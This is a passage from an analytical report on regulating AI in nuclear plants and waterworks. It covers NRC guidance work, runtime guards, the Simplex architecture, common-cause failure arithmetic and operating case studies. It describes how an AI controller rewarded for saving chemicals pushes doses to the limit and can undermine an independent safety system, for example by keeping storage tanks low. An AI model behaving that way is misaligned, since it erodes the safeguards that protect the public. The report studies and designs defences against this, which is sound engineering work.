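However, two of the three things the institute asked about concern permission, and only the last concerns evidence. A guide can be flexible enough to allow a neural network but still give a reviewer no way to tell a good network from a bad one. In its entry on safety-related software, the institute judged the existing guides adequate but said that guides and standards might have to account for special features of AI, such as its need for data that cover many plant conditions. It warned that anomalous outputs are always possible. A fail-safe design would have to detect inputs unlike the training data, detect odd outputs, and stop errors from spreading. It would be easy to add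 these requirements to a guide, but an applicant would then have to show that the detection works.

### What the NRC has done since

At a public workshop in September 2024, companies asked the NRC for regulatory sandboxes where they could work with the regulator on the problems of safety-related AI (Lamb, *Summary of the September 17, 2024, Public Workshop on Artificial Intelligence*). Five months later, NRC data scientist Matt Dennis said federal regulations were flexible enough to adapt to AI, but he cautioned that matters become "a little more nuanced" when someone has to verify that an AI system is explainable enough to meet the standards (Nextgov, *Nuclear Regulatory Commission to examine more nuanced requirements for AI*, 2025).

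An NRC working group then compared nine ways of filling the gaps. It preferred five, which range from a desk guide for staff to a single regulatory guide for all uses of AI (Dennis, 2025, *AI Regulatory Gap Analysis Working Group*). The four it liked least were revising the existing guides one by one, relying on AI standards from professional bodies, writing new regulations, and changing nothing. The group recommended that each technical area choose its own form of guidance, starting with likely uses such as on-line monitoring. It also observed that without guidance, both applicants and reviewers struggle to tell whether an application is complete.

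The most advanced work concerns condition monitoring, which uses sensor data to find worn or failing equipment. *Public Meeting on Digital Condition Monitoring and Maintenance and Diagnostic (M&D) Centers* (Iyengar, 2026) describes a February 2026 NRC report that explores grading the agency's scrutiny by four factors: how much the equipment matters to safety, whether the software describes, diagnoses or predicts, what follows if it is wrong, and how well proven the method is. A new program that predicts when a safety pump will fail would get much more scrutiny than a proven one that charts the vibration of an unimportant pump. In May 2026 the agency was still developing a framework for judging machine learning used to monitor passive components, such as pipes, which work without moving parts.

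The NRC has also been working on a tabletop exercise on machine learning for condition monitoring with Argonne and Sandia national laboratories. NRC's *Data Science and Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Applications Workshops* lists a March 2026 session on the draft report. The agency held its seventh AI workshop on 15 September 2026. NRC's *Super Intelligence* (2026) says the workshop covered the agency's own uses of AI and progress on regulatory and technical questions across the industry, but announces no new guidance from it. Two years after the gap assessment, the agency had much research and a preferred approach, but the general guide to AI was still only a listed option.

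### A precedent from 2000

The NRC's working group points to older evaluations of machine learning as a basis for judging new ones. The most useful of these covers the calibration of safety-related sensors. Technicians traditionally calibrate these sensors by hand each time the plant stops to refuel. This is wasteful because fewer than 5% of the instruments need correction, according to the NRC's *Technical Review of On-Line Monitoring Techniques for Performance Assessment*. A faulty sensor also stays in service until the next stop, and manual calibration can damage working equipment.

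On-line monitoring replaces part of this work with a statistical anomaly detector, a model of how the plant's readings normally vary together. The gap between a reading and the model's estimate is called the residual:

r = x − x̂

Here x is the sensor's reading and x̂ is the model's estimate. If the real pressure rises, related readings rise too, the estimate follows them, and the residual stays small. If one sensor drifts alone, its residual grows. Suppose, with invented limits, that a plant accepts residuals up to 10 pounds per square inch and treats a sensor as inoperable when its residual exceeds 25. A sensor reading 2,250 when the model estimates 2,235 has a residual of 15, so staff would schedule a calibration but could keep using the sensor.

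The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), the US power industry's research body, formed a group in 1994 to win approval for this method. The NRC accepted the general concept in July 2000, after a first submission in 1995 and a detailed one in 1998. It didn't endorse either of the two algorithms EPRI described. Each plant had to choose and justify its own algorithm and meet 14 conditions, which EPRI's *On-Line Monitoring Technical Specification Instruments* (2002) sets out in full.

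Several conditions limit how wrong the monitoring may be. The owner had to put numerical bounds on all the uncertainty in the estimates and show that the method's weaknesses had an insignificant effect on safety. Sensors were classed as acceptable, needing calibration, or inoperable, and the limits between these classes had to agree with the calculations behind the plant's trip settings. The owner needed confidence at the "95%/95%" level that an acceptable sensor's drift was no greater than those calculations allowed. Engineers usually take this to mean 95% confidence that the statement holds in at least 95% of cases. The plant's technical specifications, the operating limits attached to its licence, had to state the deviation at which a sensor counted as inoperable.

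The algorithm had to distinguish a real change in the plant from instrument drift, and handle noise and readings taken at slightly different moments. Staff procedures had to cover anything it could not do. The owner also had to account for sensors being checked at only one point in their range while the plant ran at steady power. EPRI had studied how far many instruments drift. For instruments outside that study, the owner needed either calibration records and an analysis covering start-up, shutdown and trips, or proof that the instrument performed at least as well as a similar one in the study.

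The remaining conditions came from familiar nuclear practice. Monitoring equipment had to stay isolated from the safety instruments, and the plant had to keep its layers of defence against instrument failure. Quality assurance applied to the engineering and the software, and staff had to control every version of the algorithm. They also had to test all its functions with simulated signals of known accuracy before first use and again before each scheduled check.

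EPRI's plan kept manual calibration as a backup. Staff would check the residuals every three months and calibrate at least one sensor of each redundant group in every fuel cycle, and no sensor would go more than eight years without calibration. With three sensors and an 18-month cycle, staff would calibrate the first at 18 months, the second at 36 and the third at 54. At a typical four-loop Westinghouse plant, the minimum number of calibrations per cycle would fall from 67 to 23.

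This is close to an ideal example for people who favour the existing rules. The NRC dealt with a method that learns from data without needing a new law, and it left the choice of algorithm open. Its later technical review included neural networks among the candidates.

The precedent is narrow, though, because the model only helps decide when a technician visits a sensor. It takes its data from the far side of the isolation devices and cannot cause or prevent a trip. The conditions also excluded instruments that normally read at the top or bottom of their range, unless an owner could justify including them. Pressure in the containment building, for example, hardly changes in normal operation but becomes vital in an accident, so the model has almost no data to learn from at the level that matters. The technical review lists error-free training data covering the future operating range among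 the assumptions that owners had yet to verify, and a model meant for accidents would lack such data.

The regulator remained concerned about common-cause errors. In 2020 Analysis and Measurement Services asked the NRC to approve a simpler form of monitoring for pressure sensors, which compares each sensor with the average of its group. According to the draft evaluation, this could identify 31 of 35 known kinds of sensor failure. But if every sensor in a group drifts the same way, the average drifts with them and the comparison does not reveal the error. The method therefore needed a check from outside the data, even though it has no learned component. NRC staff asked for evidence from operating plants, and the method limits how long a group may run before at least one of its sensors is calibrated.

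### Autonomous microreactors under Part 57

The NRC's proposed Part 57, published on 1 May 2026, would create a faster route to a licence for microreactors and other reactors that could do little harm off site. According to the law firm Pillsbury (2026), eligibility would depend on the radiation dose an accident could cause, the amount of fuel, and design features such as how the reactor removes heat. Pillsbury notes that there would be no fixed limit on power. The comment period closed on 15 June, and it is unconfirmed whether the rule has since become final.

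NRC's *Proposed Part 57* would let applicants include features for remote or autonomous operation. The rule would adjust staffing and qualification requirements where operators have less to do, and one licensed operator might oversee several reactors. Where no operator action is critical to safety, a company could propose its own fitness-for-duty programme, the checks that keep impaired staff from working. Targeted inspections would replace full-time on-site inspectors.

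Many microreactors are designed to cool themselves by gravity and natural circulation, with little or no operator action when something goes wrong. POWER Magazine's *NRC Unveils Part 57* reports that the NRC could therefore analyse a single worst-case accident instead of a long list of possible ones. If the worst case is tolerable with nobody at the controls, the quality of the controls matters much less. That reasoning holds for AI only if the worst case includes the most harmful thing the AI could do with the equipment it controls.

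These provisions do not single out learned components, and a developer could meet them with ordinary automation. They matter for AI because they would change quality assurance. Applicants could use industry-approved programmes instead of Appendix B and propose codes and standards that the NRC has not used before. They would still have to show adequate confidence in safety-related equipment, and the NRC would review their choices.

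Supporters of relying on existing rules argue that the software standards are strict enough to catch a bad AI system, but the first commercial reactors to run autonomously might not have to follow those standards, which weakens the case. The rules are also changing quickly. *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (Patel, 2026) describes a further 553-page proposal to change reactor licensing. The NRC asked for comments on whether remote and autonomous operation need more guidance, so it evidently regards the matter as open.

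### Drinking water has limits but no AI rule

Drinking-water law is more neutral about technology than nuclear law because it mostly regulates the water rather than the software. Neither EPA nor the Drinking Water Inspectorate, which oversees water quality in England and Wales, appears to have a rule specifically for AI in water treatment.

In the United States, the limits on turbidity, chlorine residual and CT apply whether a person or a program sets the dose. Plants that treat surface water must also have staff who meet the state's qualification requirements. America's Water Infrastructure Act of 2018 requires systems serving more than 3,300 people to assess their risks every five years, including risks to their automated systems. In England, regulations require water companies to assess risks at each treatment works and disinfect water properly, and separate rules cover the security of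 larger suppliers' networks. In the EU, the AI Act will add duties for safety components.

The closest thing to a standard for autonomous waterworks is a policy in *Recommended Standards for Water Works*, which ten US states and Ontario maintain together. The policy predates the current interest in AI and covers surface-water plants that run unattended. It calls for automatic shutdown on any major alarm, no automatic restart afterwards, and an engineering report that identifies every critical function. A certified operator must be on standby at all times, and the owner must plan a demonstration period of at least six months with an operator on duty. The plant also needs enough stored water to supply customers during a shutdown.

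A learned component could fit into these requirements fairly easily, since they concern what the plant does when control fails. Six months of supervised running would probably also reveal an obviously bad dosing model, but would be much less likely to include a ten-year flood.

The policy has no requirements for training data, drift or retraining, and no water regulator appears to have published a review of gaps in its rules like the NRC's. The most common gap would probably be the same one the NRC found: rules that require a qualified person to operate a plant don't specify how much of that work the person may leave to a model.

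Voluntary guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) might help. NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework in 2023 and has been preparing a profile, or adapted version, for critical infrastructure such as water and energy. Neither document binds a waterworks unless a regulator or a contract requires it. The profile would be more useful to water companies than to nuclear operators, because a small water company has no equivalent of IEC 60880 to start from.

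### The case against AI in licensing

Sofia Guerra and Heidy Khlaaf make the best-known case against the current push to combine AI with nuclear power in *Fission for Algorithms* (November 2025), a report for the AI Now Institute. Both have worked on the safety of critical systems. Much of their argument is about regulation. They object that governments are using AI companies' electricity needs, and talk of an AI race, to justify weakening nuclear safeguards. They also object to using generative AI to write or speed up licensing documents.

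They object to AI-written documents because writing a safety analysis makes engineers ask how each part could fail, and engineers often change the design because of what they find. If a language model produces a plausible document from earlier applications, the company may have the document without having done that analysis. An error in the text, such as a figure taken from an older version of the design, could also be hard to notice, and serious accidents often result from a combination of small errors.

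Companies and regulators are already moving towards using AI in nuclear regulation. At the NRC's 2024 workshop, Microsoft presented a tool that generates application documents for small reactors. The NRC's strategic plan lists generative AI for reviewing applications to raise a reactor's power, for licence renewals and for helping to write rules. If an applicant and a regulator relied on similar models, both could miss the same flaw, and the review would be less independent.

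Defenders of these tools can reply that many uses are more modest. Jeremy Bowen, who heads the NRC's office for advanced reactors, told POWER Magazine that the agency was exploring AI to compare new applications with approved designs and to find precedents in past decisions. NRC staff would still make the judgement. This answers part of the objection, but if a comparison tool overlooks a changed valve, reviewers may skip it too, so it is safer to use AI to add questions to a review than to remove them.

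Whether to use AI in licensing is a separate question from whether to use it in a control room. A regulator could ban language models from licensing and still approve a dosing model after a review done entirely by people. It could also rely on documents written by a language model to license a plant that contains no AI.

### The case against AI in operation

Opponents of using AI in operation argue that the evidence needed for a protection or control function does not exist. Khlaaf argued in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023) that engineers can assess an AI system's safety only for a defined use in a defined setting. A coagulant model for one river at least has a defined setting, but a general-purpose language model does not, so tests of its average ability are weak evidence of how it would behave during a loss of cooling.

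Official plans go well beyond narrow models. Slides from the US Department of Energy describe future nuclear operation with under 5% human intervention. The figure is hard to interpret without knowing what it is a percentage of. A reactor at steady power needs few decisions on most days, so automation might handle 95% of them without facing a difficult one. If the remaining 5% are the emergencies, people would have to take over at the worst moments with little recent practice. How well people catch a machine's mistakes is disputed, but a low percentage is not evidence of safety either way.

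Critics can also quote standards and regulators. IEC 61508, the standard behind the SIL grades, lists the use of AI to correct faults as "not recommended" at SIL 2 and above, so a designer who uses it has to justify doing so. CNSC, ONR and NRC want to make the beneficial uses of AI possible, but they concede that some uses would be very hard to justify. In a passage that MeriTalk quotes, they also called the pace of AI development "somewhat antithetical to the slow and methodical change process" of the nuclear industry.

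### How each side answers the other

People who favour the existing rules can point out that keeping AI out also has drawbacks. In a plant with a 24-month fuel cycle, manual calibration can leave a drifting sensor in place for up to two years, whereas a model could flag it within months. In Milwaukee, staff with little experience of a new coagulant struggled to set the dose by hand. An imperfect advisory model can still improve on these manual methods, provided that staff don't take the absence of a warning as proof that nothing is wrong.

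They can also argue that a ban's scope is hard to define. The method EPRI preferred for its sensors in 2002 learned from past data, and so does a dosing curve that an engineer fits to last year's records. Banning every learned component would remove tools that plants have used safely for years, but a ban limited to large neural networks would not cover a small model that does something dangerous.

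Critics have a good argument that not all the gaps are small. The NRC can close some by changing the wording, such as replacing "the technician" with "the licensee". But there is no accepted way to measure a learned component's failure rate, and nobody yet knows what the missing guidance should say. The conditions of 2000 illustrate this problem. Owners could put numerical bounds on the error of a model that compares a few dozen related readings in normal running, but not on its behaviour in an accident that the plant had never had. The NRC did not ask for bounds on accident behaviour because the model had no function during an accident.

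The existing rules therefore look workable for AI that informs maintenance or gives advice that staff can check against something else. For AI that has to act correctly in an emergency, critics currently have the stronger case, because the rules would require evidence that no applicant knows how to supply. Water companies already let learned models set doses directly in normal running, and they break the law only if the water goes out of limits. To justify removing those models, critics would have to show that human operators keep the water within limits more reliably, and no published comparison seems to show that. A narrower demand, that no plant should depend on the model being right, would be easier to defend.

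## The view that AI may run a process only behind an independent safety system

Many safety engineers agree with the critics that nobody can know a learned component well enough to trust it. They would still let AI run a process if simpler equipment, which engineers do understand, can overrule the AI and keep people safe whatever the AI does. Their case depends on how good that equipment is and on whether it is independent of the AI.

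### The dependability argument

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, make the fullest case for this view. They start from the fact that engineers demand a near-complete understanding of any critical component, including how it works, how it fails, and why it has the properties that safety depends on. Passing tests doesn't provide all of that. Bloomfield and Rushby consider such understanding infeasible for learned components, so they would trust the AI as little as possible and guard it with a hierarchy of less complex systems, some of them conventional equipment built to a high standard.

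The alternative is to try to make the AI itself trustworthy. In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) call this "safe AI", as opposed to "safe use of AI", and say that developers drift towards it as AI makes up more of a system. They think it seldom produces credible assurance. For example, developers train away harmful outputs in a large language model, but the model has a huge number of defects that are each very rare, so some will always remain. CISA's guidance similarly advises that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology.

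This argument applies to capable AI too. A more capable model may make fewer mistakes, but if it is no easier to understand, engineers still can't tell which mistakes are left. The argument would be weaker if they could prove what a network does across all its possible inputs.

Engineering standards call for technology that is as simple as possible, so that people can analyse how it fails and few types of failure remain unknown. The nuclear regulators CNSC, ONR and NRC therefore suggest pairing AI with the simplest technology that can stop an unknown failure from causing harm. They also point out that AI may needlessly complicate a straightforward system. Where a failure would do little damage, less protection may be enough. Their example is a glove box, a sealed cabinet in which workers handle hazardous material through built-in gloves. If AI does the handling, the risk that it damages the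 box may be negligible compared with the radiation dose that workers avoid.

Nuclear plants already have a version of the hierarchy that Bloomfield and Rushby want. In some designs, a limitation system sits between the control system and the shutdown system. It acts early and gently, for instance by lowering the power or blocking the withdrawal of control rods, so that the reactor may never have to trip. Each system does less than the one before it and is easier to understand. The control system can be complicated because the plant's safety doesn't depend on it, and a learned controller could in principle replace it.

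A simple safety device can guard against a complicated controller's errors because checking an action is often much easier than choosing it. For example, a model may have to account for temperature, acidity, flow, cost and the state of the river to choose a good chlorine dose, but the safety device can check that the dose is high enough with one short calculation.

The approach also makes configuration control easier. If the safety argument depends on the guard, staff can retrain the model every month without approving each version as if it were safety equipment. They would still have to check that a new version doesn't trigger the guard more often than the old one did.

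### How a runtime guard works

A runtime guard sits between the AI and the equipment. When the AI proposes an action, such as a new pump speed, the guard checks it against an envelope, the range of actions and plant conditions that engineers have shown to be safe. The envelope may limit the size of an action, how fast it changes, and the state the plant may be in at the time. Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues built an AI system of this kind at the company MSBAI. Their paper, *GURU* (2026), treats every hard limit as a veto, so an action that breaks one limit fails however well it scores on everything else.

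The guard passes an action inside the envelope to the equipment unchanged. If an action falls outside, the guard can clamp it, replacing it with the nearest permitted value, or reject it. Clamping suits a small overshoot. Rejection is safer when a value is far outside the envelope or follows a long run of clamped values, because either suggests a problem with the model or its data.

Clamping tends to keep a plant constantly at the edge of its permitted range when the AI's job is to save money. A model rewarded for using less chemical will tend to propose doses at or below the minimum, and the guard will keep raising the low ones to exactly the minimum. Designers can avoid this by giving the AI a narrower range than the guard enforces and by treating frequent clamping as a fault.

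When the guard rejects an action, a fallback controller takes over. Engineers call this arrangement the Simplex architecture. The fallback can be an ordinary feedback controller that adjusts a valve or pump according to one measurement. It may waste chemicals or energy, but it has to be able to bring the plant back from any state in which the guard might hand it over. The guard must therefore act before the plant reaches the limit:

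switching point = limit + (fastest rate of fall × response time)

Suppose a storage tank must hold at least 2.0 metres of water, its level can fall by 1 centimetre a minute, and a standby pump takes 20 minutes to start. The guard must switch when the level falls to 2.2 metres. A plant that responds more slowly needs a wider margin, which leaves the AI a smaller operating range.

The guard should also raise an alarm that shows staff what it changed and why. If the guard corrects the model silently, the model can keep failing for months before anyone investigates. CISA advises caution with AI that directly influences control, because problems can escalate before operators notice them. But it also warns that false alarms distract operators and can cause needless stoppages.

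The last step is to hand control back to the AI. CNSC, ONR and NRC list when and how to do this among the questions designers must settle. A cautious plant might require that staff have found the cause, readings have stayed normal for several hours, all the AI's proposals over that time would have passed the check, and a named person agrees. The conditions for return should also be stricter than those for removal. If the guard in the tank example switched the AI off at 2.2 metres and on again at 2.21, control could pass back and forth every few minutes.

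CISA's guidance turns much of this into advice for plant owners. Any process that uses AI should be able to revert to traditional automation or manual control. Owners should decide in advance how poor the AI's output must be before the plant defaults to a system without AI. They should include ways to bypass or replace the AI in their safety and incident procedures, and get vendors to let operators switch AI features off. The advice is voluntary, and owners set the thresholds themselves. CISA also wants owners to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop. This is stricter than the dependability argument requires, because an engineer who trusts the independent safety system could in principle accept an AI that runs unattended.

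A simple guard has to be conservative. If it measures only the flow and the chlorine residual, its designers must assume the coldest water and the most resistant germs, so it will sometimes reject a safe dose. A more detailed guard rejects fewer safe actions but is harder to verify, and one as accurate as the AI might be just as hard to understand.

### A dosing example

Suppose a waterworks needs a CT (disinfectant concentration multiplied by contact time) of 30 mg·min/L. At normal flow the water spends 60 minutes in the contact tank, so the guard calculates the lowest safe residual as 30 ÷ 60 = 0.5 mg/L. The AI has been holding the residual at 0.6 mg/L, and the guard allows this.

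Demand then rises and the flow doubles. This halves the contact time to 30 minutes, so the minimum residual becomes 30 ÷ 30 = 1.0. The AI again outputs 0.6, perhaps because its training data included few such surges. That would give a CT of only 18, so the guard rejects the value, imposes 1.0, and raises an alarm.

A guard with a fixed minimum of 0.5 would have accepted the request. This guard catches the error because it recalculates the limit from the flow, but that makes it dependent on the flow meter. If the meter missed the surge, the guard would still calculate the limit from 60 minutes of contact and accept 0.6.

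Raising the dose also does nothing for water that is already in the tank. Suppose, for simplicity, that the water moves through in order and the residual stays constant along the way. Water that had spent *t* minutes in the tank when the flow doubled would cover the rest of the distance in half the usual time, so its total contact time would be:

t + (60 − t) ÷ 2 = 30 + t/2 minutes

At a residual of 0.6, water needs 50 minutes to reach a CT of 30, so only water that had been in the tank for at least 40 minutes when the surge began gets enough. From about 10 minutes after the surge, the water leaving the tank has had too little, and this continues until the first water with the higher dose comes out at 30 minutes.

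A better guard would control the flow as well as the dose. It could first raise the residual to 1.0 and hold the flow at its old rate for 40 minutes while stored water met the extra demand. By then all the water with the lower dose would have spent at least 40 minutes in the tank, and the flow could safely double.

The guard also needs an upper limit on the residual, because disinfectants and their byproducts can harm health. If the flow rose so high that the lowest safe residual exceeded the highest permitted one, no dose would be acceptable, and the guard would have to reduce or stop the flow.

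### How independent the safeguards are

Suppose that errors by an AI controller push a process towards its safety limit twice a year, and that a separate protection system has a probability of failure on demand of 0.001. If the two fail independently, harmful events happen 2 × 0.001 = 0.002 times a year, or once in 500 years on average. Many owners would accept that rate for a serious but local accident, even though the AI is fairly unreliable.

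Now suppose that 5% of the excursions begin with a false sensor reading that also blinds the protection system. On those occasions the protection always fails. If β is the share of excursions with such a common cause, the number of harmful events a year is:

h = d × [β + (1 − β) × pfd]

With *d* = 2 and β = 0.05, this comes to about 0.10 harmful events a year, or one every ten years. The risk is about 50 times higher, even though the AI is no worse than before and the protection equipment is the same.

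| Share of excursions that also blind the protection | Harmful events a year | Average interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.002 | 500 years |
| 0.1% | 0.004 | 250 years |
| 1% | 0.022 | 45 years |
| 5% | 0.102 | 10 years |

Even a share of one in 1,000 doubles the risk. Nobody could confirm a share that small by watching the plant, because at two excursions a year, 1,000 excursions would take 500 years. Engineers therefore have to base their case for independence on the design, by tracing every sensor, cable, power supply and piece of software that the two systems have in common.

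Bloomfield and Rushby go further and argue that nobody can validate a claim of independent failure. Two systems with no shared parts may still fail together because some conditions are difficult for both. Suppose an AI controller and its guard each fail on 1% of days. If their failures were independent, both would fail on one day in 10,000. But if all the failures fall on the 10% of days when the river is in flood, each system fails on a tenth of those days. If the failures are independent of each other on flood days, both systems fail on 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 of all days, or one in 1,000, which is ten times as often. A flood could plausibly make both systems more likely to fail at a waterworks, because it brings water unlike the AI's training data and fouls the sensors the guard depends on.

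Some practical steps can reduce the overlap. The guard can have its own chlorine analyser, of a different make or type, on a separate sample line. The AI can receive copies of the protection system's readings through one-way links, as reactor control systems already do. Staff can compare the AI's sensors with the guard's and treat a disagreement as a fault. None of these steps prevents a shared error in the limit itself. If an engineer enters the wrong volume for the contact tank, both systems will work from the wrong contact time. An attacker could also falsify both sets of readings.

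An AI can weaken an independent safety system without altering it. Suppose a model cuts pumping costs by keeping a town's storage tanks low. Every reading stays within its limit, but when the safety system later shuts off unsafe water, a shutdown that was meant to be safe leaves the town with too little water to keep its pipes under pressure. The safety system's limits therefore have to cover the conditions that make a shutdown safe, such as a minimum tank level, as well as water quality.

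Reactors and waterworks are easier to guard than many other systems because conventional instruments can measure quantities such as pressure and chlorine residual. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that a guard for a self-driving car, by contrast, may need AI to recognise other vehicles. Water treatment has a weak point, however, because no conventional instrument detects parasites in flowing water. A guard based on turbidity would have had a strong signal in the Milwaukee outbreak but almost none in the Las Vegas outbreak.

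### More demands on the protection system

The first calculation above also shows why the quality of the AI matters even if the safeguards work. If experienced operators caused only one excursion in ten years, the same protection system would allow one harmful event in 10,000 years. With an AI that causes two excursions a year, harmful events would be 20 times as frequent. A key safety principle for CNSC, ONR and NRC is that a plant should not put undue stress on its reactor protection systems.

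Frequent demands also change how engineers have to rate the protection. Above one demand a year, they must use the SIL ranges for dangerous failures per hour instead of those for pfd. One reason is that the pfd calculation includes the benefit of routine tests, in which staff find hidden faults before the next real demand, and this benefit shrinks as real demands come closer together. If an AI causes two demands a year, the plant's owner can't simply rely on a pfd from the time when people ran the plant.

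A guard that acts before the protection system can bring the number of demands on that system back down. If the guard catches 19 of every 20 excursions, demands fall from two a year to one in ten years, the same rate as with the human operators in the example. An owner needs far less evidence to show that a guard catches 95% of excursions than to show a pfd of 0.001. But the benefit shrinks in the same way as before if the guard and the protection system share causes of failure.

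Supporters of AI can fairly reply that a good controller might keep the process steadier than people do, and so place fewer demands on the protection system. A plant could test this by counting how often its interlocks, guards and trips act before and after it installs the AI. Companies that run such systems have published a good deal about savings in steam and chemicals, but hardly any of these counts.

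### Four years at a chemical plant

The best-documented long run of a learned controller behind conventional safeguards is at ENEOS Materials' synthetic rubber plant in Yokkaichi, Japan. The plant uses a distillation column to separate butadiene, one of its raw materials, from similar liquids. The liquid level in the column has to stay steady to maintain product quality, and heating the column with waste heat from elsewhere saves steam. Conventional controllers couldn't balance these aims, so operators adjusted two valves by hand about every 15 minutes, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*. Yokogawa, the automation company that supplied the AI, sponsored the article.

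Yokogawa developed the reinforcement learning algorithm with the Nara Institute of Science and Technology in 2018. It tried the algorithm on a control training system in 2019 and on a simulated plant in 2020, as JPT's *Artificial Intelligence Autonomously Controls Plant for 35 Days* reports. For the Yokkaichi project, the team built a simulator from the plant's data and trained the model in it. Engineers then examined the model's behaviour, and sent the model back for more training if they couldn't explain what it did or see a clear energy saving.

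For the next six months, the AI only gave advice. Operators reviewed the valve settings it recommended and typed in the ones they accepted. After that, the AI controlled the valves directly, but rule-based limits restricted its actions. The plant's existing alarms and interlocks, which automatically block or stop unsafe operations, stayed active. Operators could switch the AI off at any time and return to conventional control. Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at ENEOS Materials, said the AI was "never the only safety barrier".

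The first direct test ran for 840 hours, from 17 January to 21 February 2022. At the old pace, operators would have made about 3,360 rounds of adjustments in that time. The companies report that nobody had to take over and that all the product met its specification, although rain and snow caused sudden changes in temperature. But in Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, one employee recalls several phone calls from operators asking if they could stop the AI, because it moved the valves in ways that hadn't occurred to them.

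Yokogawa (2023) reported that the AI kept the level stable for almost a year, while the outdoor temperature varied by about 40°C, and that it used 40% less steam than manual control. By 2026 the AI had run for more than four years without any problem that Sakura attributed to the model. It keeps the level within 5% of its target, and the plant's staff hope to keep it within 2%.

All these results come from the company that sells the system and the company that bought it. The steam figure compares the AI with operators who made an adjustment every 15 minutes, so part of the saving may come from adjusting more often. The companies' accounts also differ on how well the model handled changes to the plant. According to the 2023 announcement, the same model remained usable after the plant was modified during a maintenance shutdown. Yokogawa later reported that a new, more stable version went into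 operation after the shutdown in early 2022. Both accounts can be true if the announcement referred to a later shutdown or used "the same model" in a broader sense, but only the announcement's account would show that the model tolerates changes in the plant.

The record is good evidence that a learned controller can run a narrow task well for years. It is weaker evidence that the safeguards would stop a controller that behaved badly, because the companies don't say how often the limits or interlocks had to act. If they never did, the plant's four years of operation didn't show whether they work when needed. At 95% confidence, four years without a serious failure can't rule out an average rate of one every 16 months.

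An impure product is also easier to correct at a chemical plant than at a waterworks, because staff can hold back the butadiene or process it again, but nobody can recall tap water.

### Guarded AI in waterworks

The closest parallel in drinking water is in Drayton Valley, a town of about 8,000 people in Alberta. Amii's *ISL Adapt* (2021) describes how researchers there began with a small pilot facility inside the treatment plant. It treated real river water but sent all of it to the sewer, so a reinforcement learning program could experiment without any risk to the town. This very simple physical safeguard would have worked however badly the program behaved.

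The move to the main plant took several years. For a 2022 master's thesis, *Improving Water Treatment Using Reinforcement Learning*, Liu built monitoring and control software for the small plant and studied chemical dosing from its past records, without a simulator. By October 2023, a team at Amii, an Alberta research institute, had used data from the main plant to build a simulator for training and testing programs.

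An AI system from the Edmonton company RL Core Technologies (RLCore) now helps treat Drayton Valley's water. It continually adjusts chemical doses and how often the filters are washed, according to The Logic's *The very boring ways AI is actually changing the world*. It chooses coagulant set points within what RLCore's *Drayton Valley Coagulant Dosing Agent* calls "operator managed guardrails". If staff can change these limits during a shift, the limits are only as reliable as the staff's judgement. A stricter safeguard would have limits that nobody could change without a review.

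Coagulant dosing is a sensible place to start using AI because two further barriers come after it. The plant filters its water through fine membranes, which hold back particles even when the coagulant dose is somewhat wrong, and then disinfects it. An error in the chlorine dose is harder to catch because it comes at the last stage.

Alberta Municipalities' *AI Optimizes Drayton Valley's Water Operations* reports that the AI cut chemical use by 13% and the water wasted in washing the filters by 15%. RLCore reports the same 13%, along with a "95% increase in response time", which presumably means a faster response. These figures concern cost and don't show how often the AI reached its limits or whether turbidity became steadier.

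RLCore's *Drayton Valley Backwash Agent* also reports that adjusting the washing cycle raised the membranes' permeability, the ease with which water passes through them, by 25% in ten months of 2025. The company thinks this could extend the life of the membranes, which cost $3 million to replace about every ten years. But an earlier AI program ran the comparison filters until September, so for most of that time the company wasn't comparing its system with ordinary operation. Permeability is also a poor measure of safety, because it rises when a membrane tears.

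In June 2026 RLCore launched RLTune, a general product that works on top of a plant's existing control system. It learns from a year or two of records and keeps adapting while it runs. In WaterWorld's *RLCore launches reinforcement learning tool for water system optimization*, chief executive Ganesh Rao said operators stay in control because "we don't think the world is ready" for a fully autonomous algorithm. He gave the example of a big football game, when operators know that demand will rise but the AI does not have that information. The dosing example involves the same kind of surge, and a guard that recalculates its limit from the flow would handle it even if nobody knew about the game.

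RLCore also says that RLTune uses "constrained" reinforcement learning, in which the program learns to avoid actions that break set constraints, and claims improvements of 15% to 25% in chemical and energy use. This training is useful, but it is not a runtime guard, because the constraints are still applied by the learned program itself. In conditions unlike its training data, the program may be wrong about both the best action and whether that action breaks a constraint. Separate limits are even more important for a product that keeps learning after installation.

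K-water uses AI at 43 plants, including the one at Hwaseong, south of Seoul, and has much more operating experience than Drayton Valley. If each plant ran for a year, that would be 43 plant-years, roughly ten times the ENEOS record. This experience could show how well guards work only if K-water reported how often its staff or conventional controls overrode the AI, and it does not appear to have published such a count. K-water could also gather evidence without waiting for failures. Engineers could disconnect a dosing pump, send its guard thousands of absurd or subtly wrong doses, and record how many get through. This test doesn't require understanding the AI, which is one of the main attractions of relying on a guard.

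Wastewater plants are at an earlier stage. In *Carollo Engineers To Lead Full-Scale Application Of Machine Learning*, Water Online describes a planned full-scale trial for the Water Research Foundation in which machine learning will control disinfection with chloramine, a compound of chlorine and ammonia. The project is also meant to produce a framework for other plants that reclaim wastewater. RLCore has signed a customer whose electricity costs about $250,000 a month. RLCore's simulation predicts savings of 15% to 20%, though Rao said that even 5% would be welcome. Wastewater operators usually discharge treated water to a river rather than straight to taps, so they can test the AI and its independent safety system at less risk to the public.

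## The view that AI can itself guard a safety limit, given new kinds of evidence

A conventional safety system can act only on what its instruments measure, and they do not measure the temperature inside a reactor's fuel or the parasites in flowing water. The most ambitious view of AI's role is that a learned component could monitor the limits on such quantities itself, and perhaps one day trigger the response when the plant gets too close to one. Supporters accept that ordinary test results would not justify this. They hope that error bounds, safety cases, mathematical proofs and methods for examining a model's internal workings will provide the missing evidence.

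### Why anyone would want a learned guard

The best argument for letting a learned model guard a safety limit is that plants already rely on estimates, and these are sometimes poor. At one US station, the computer model of the core disagreed with the neutron detectors by up to 15% in some places for long periods, according to *Machine Learning Enhancement of BWR Neutron Flux Measurement and Calibration* (2025). Learned models cut the uncertainty of such predictions to between a quarter and a third of what it had been. If the older calculation also has errors, a regulator can reasonably ask which method's errors are smaller and better understood.

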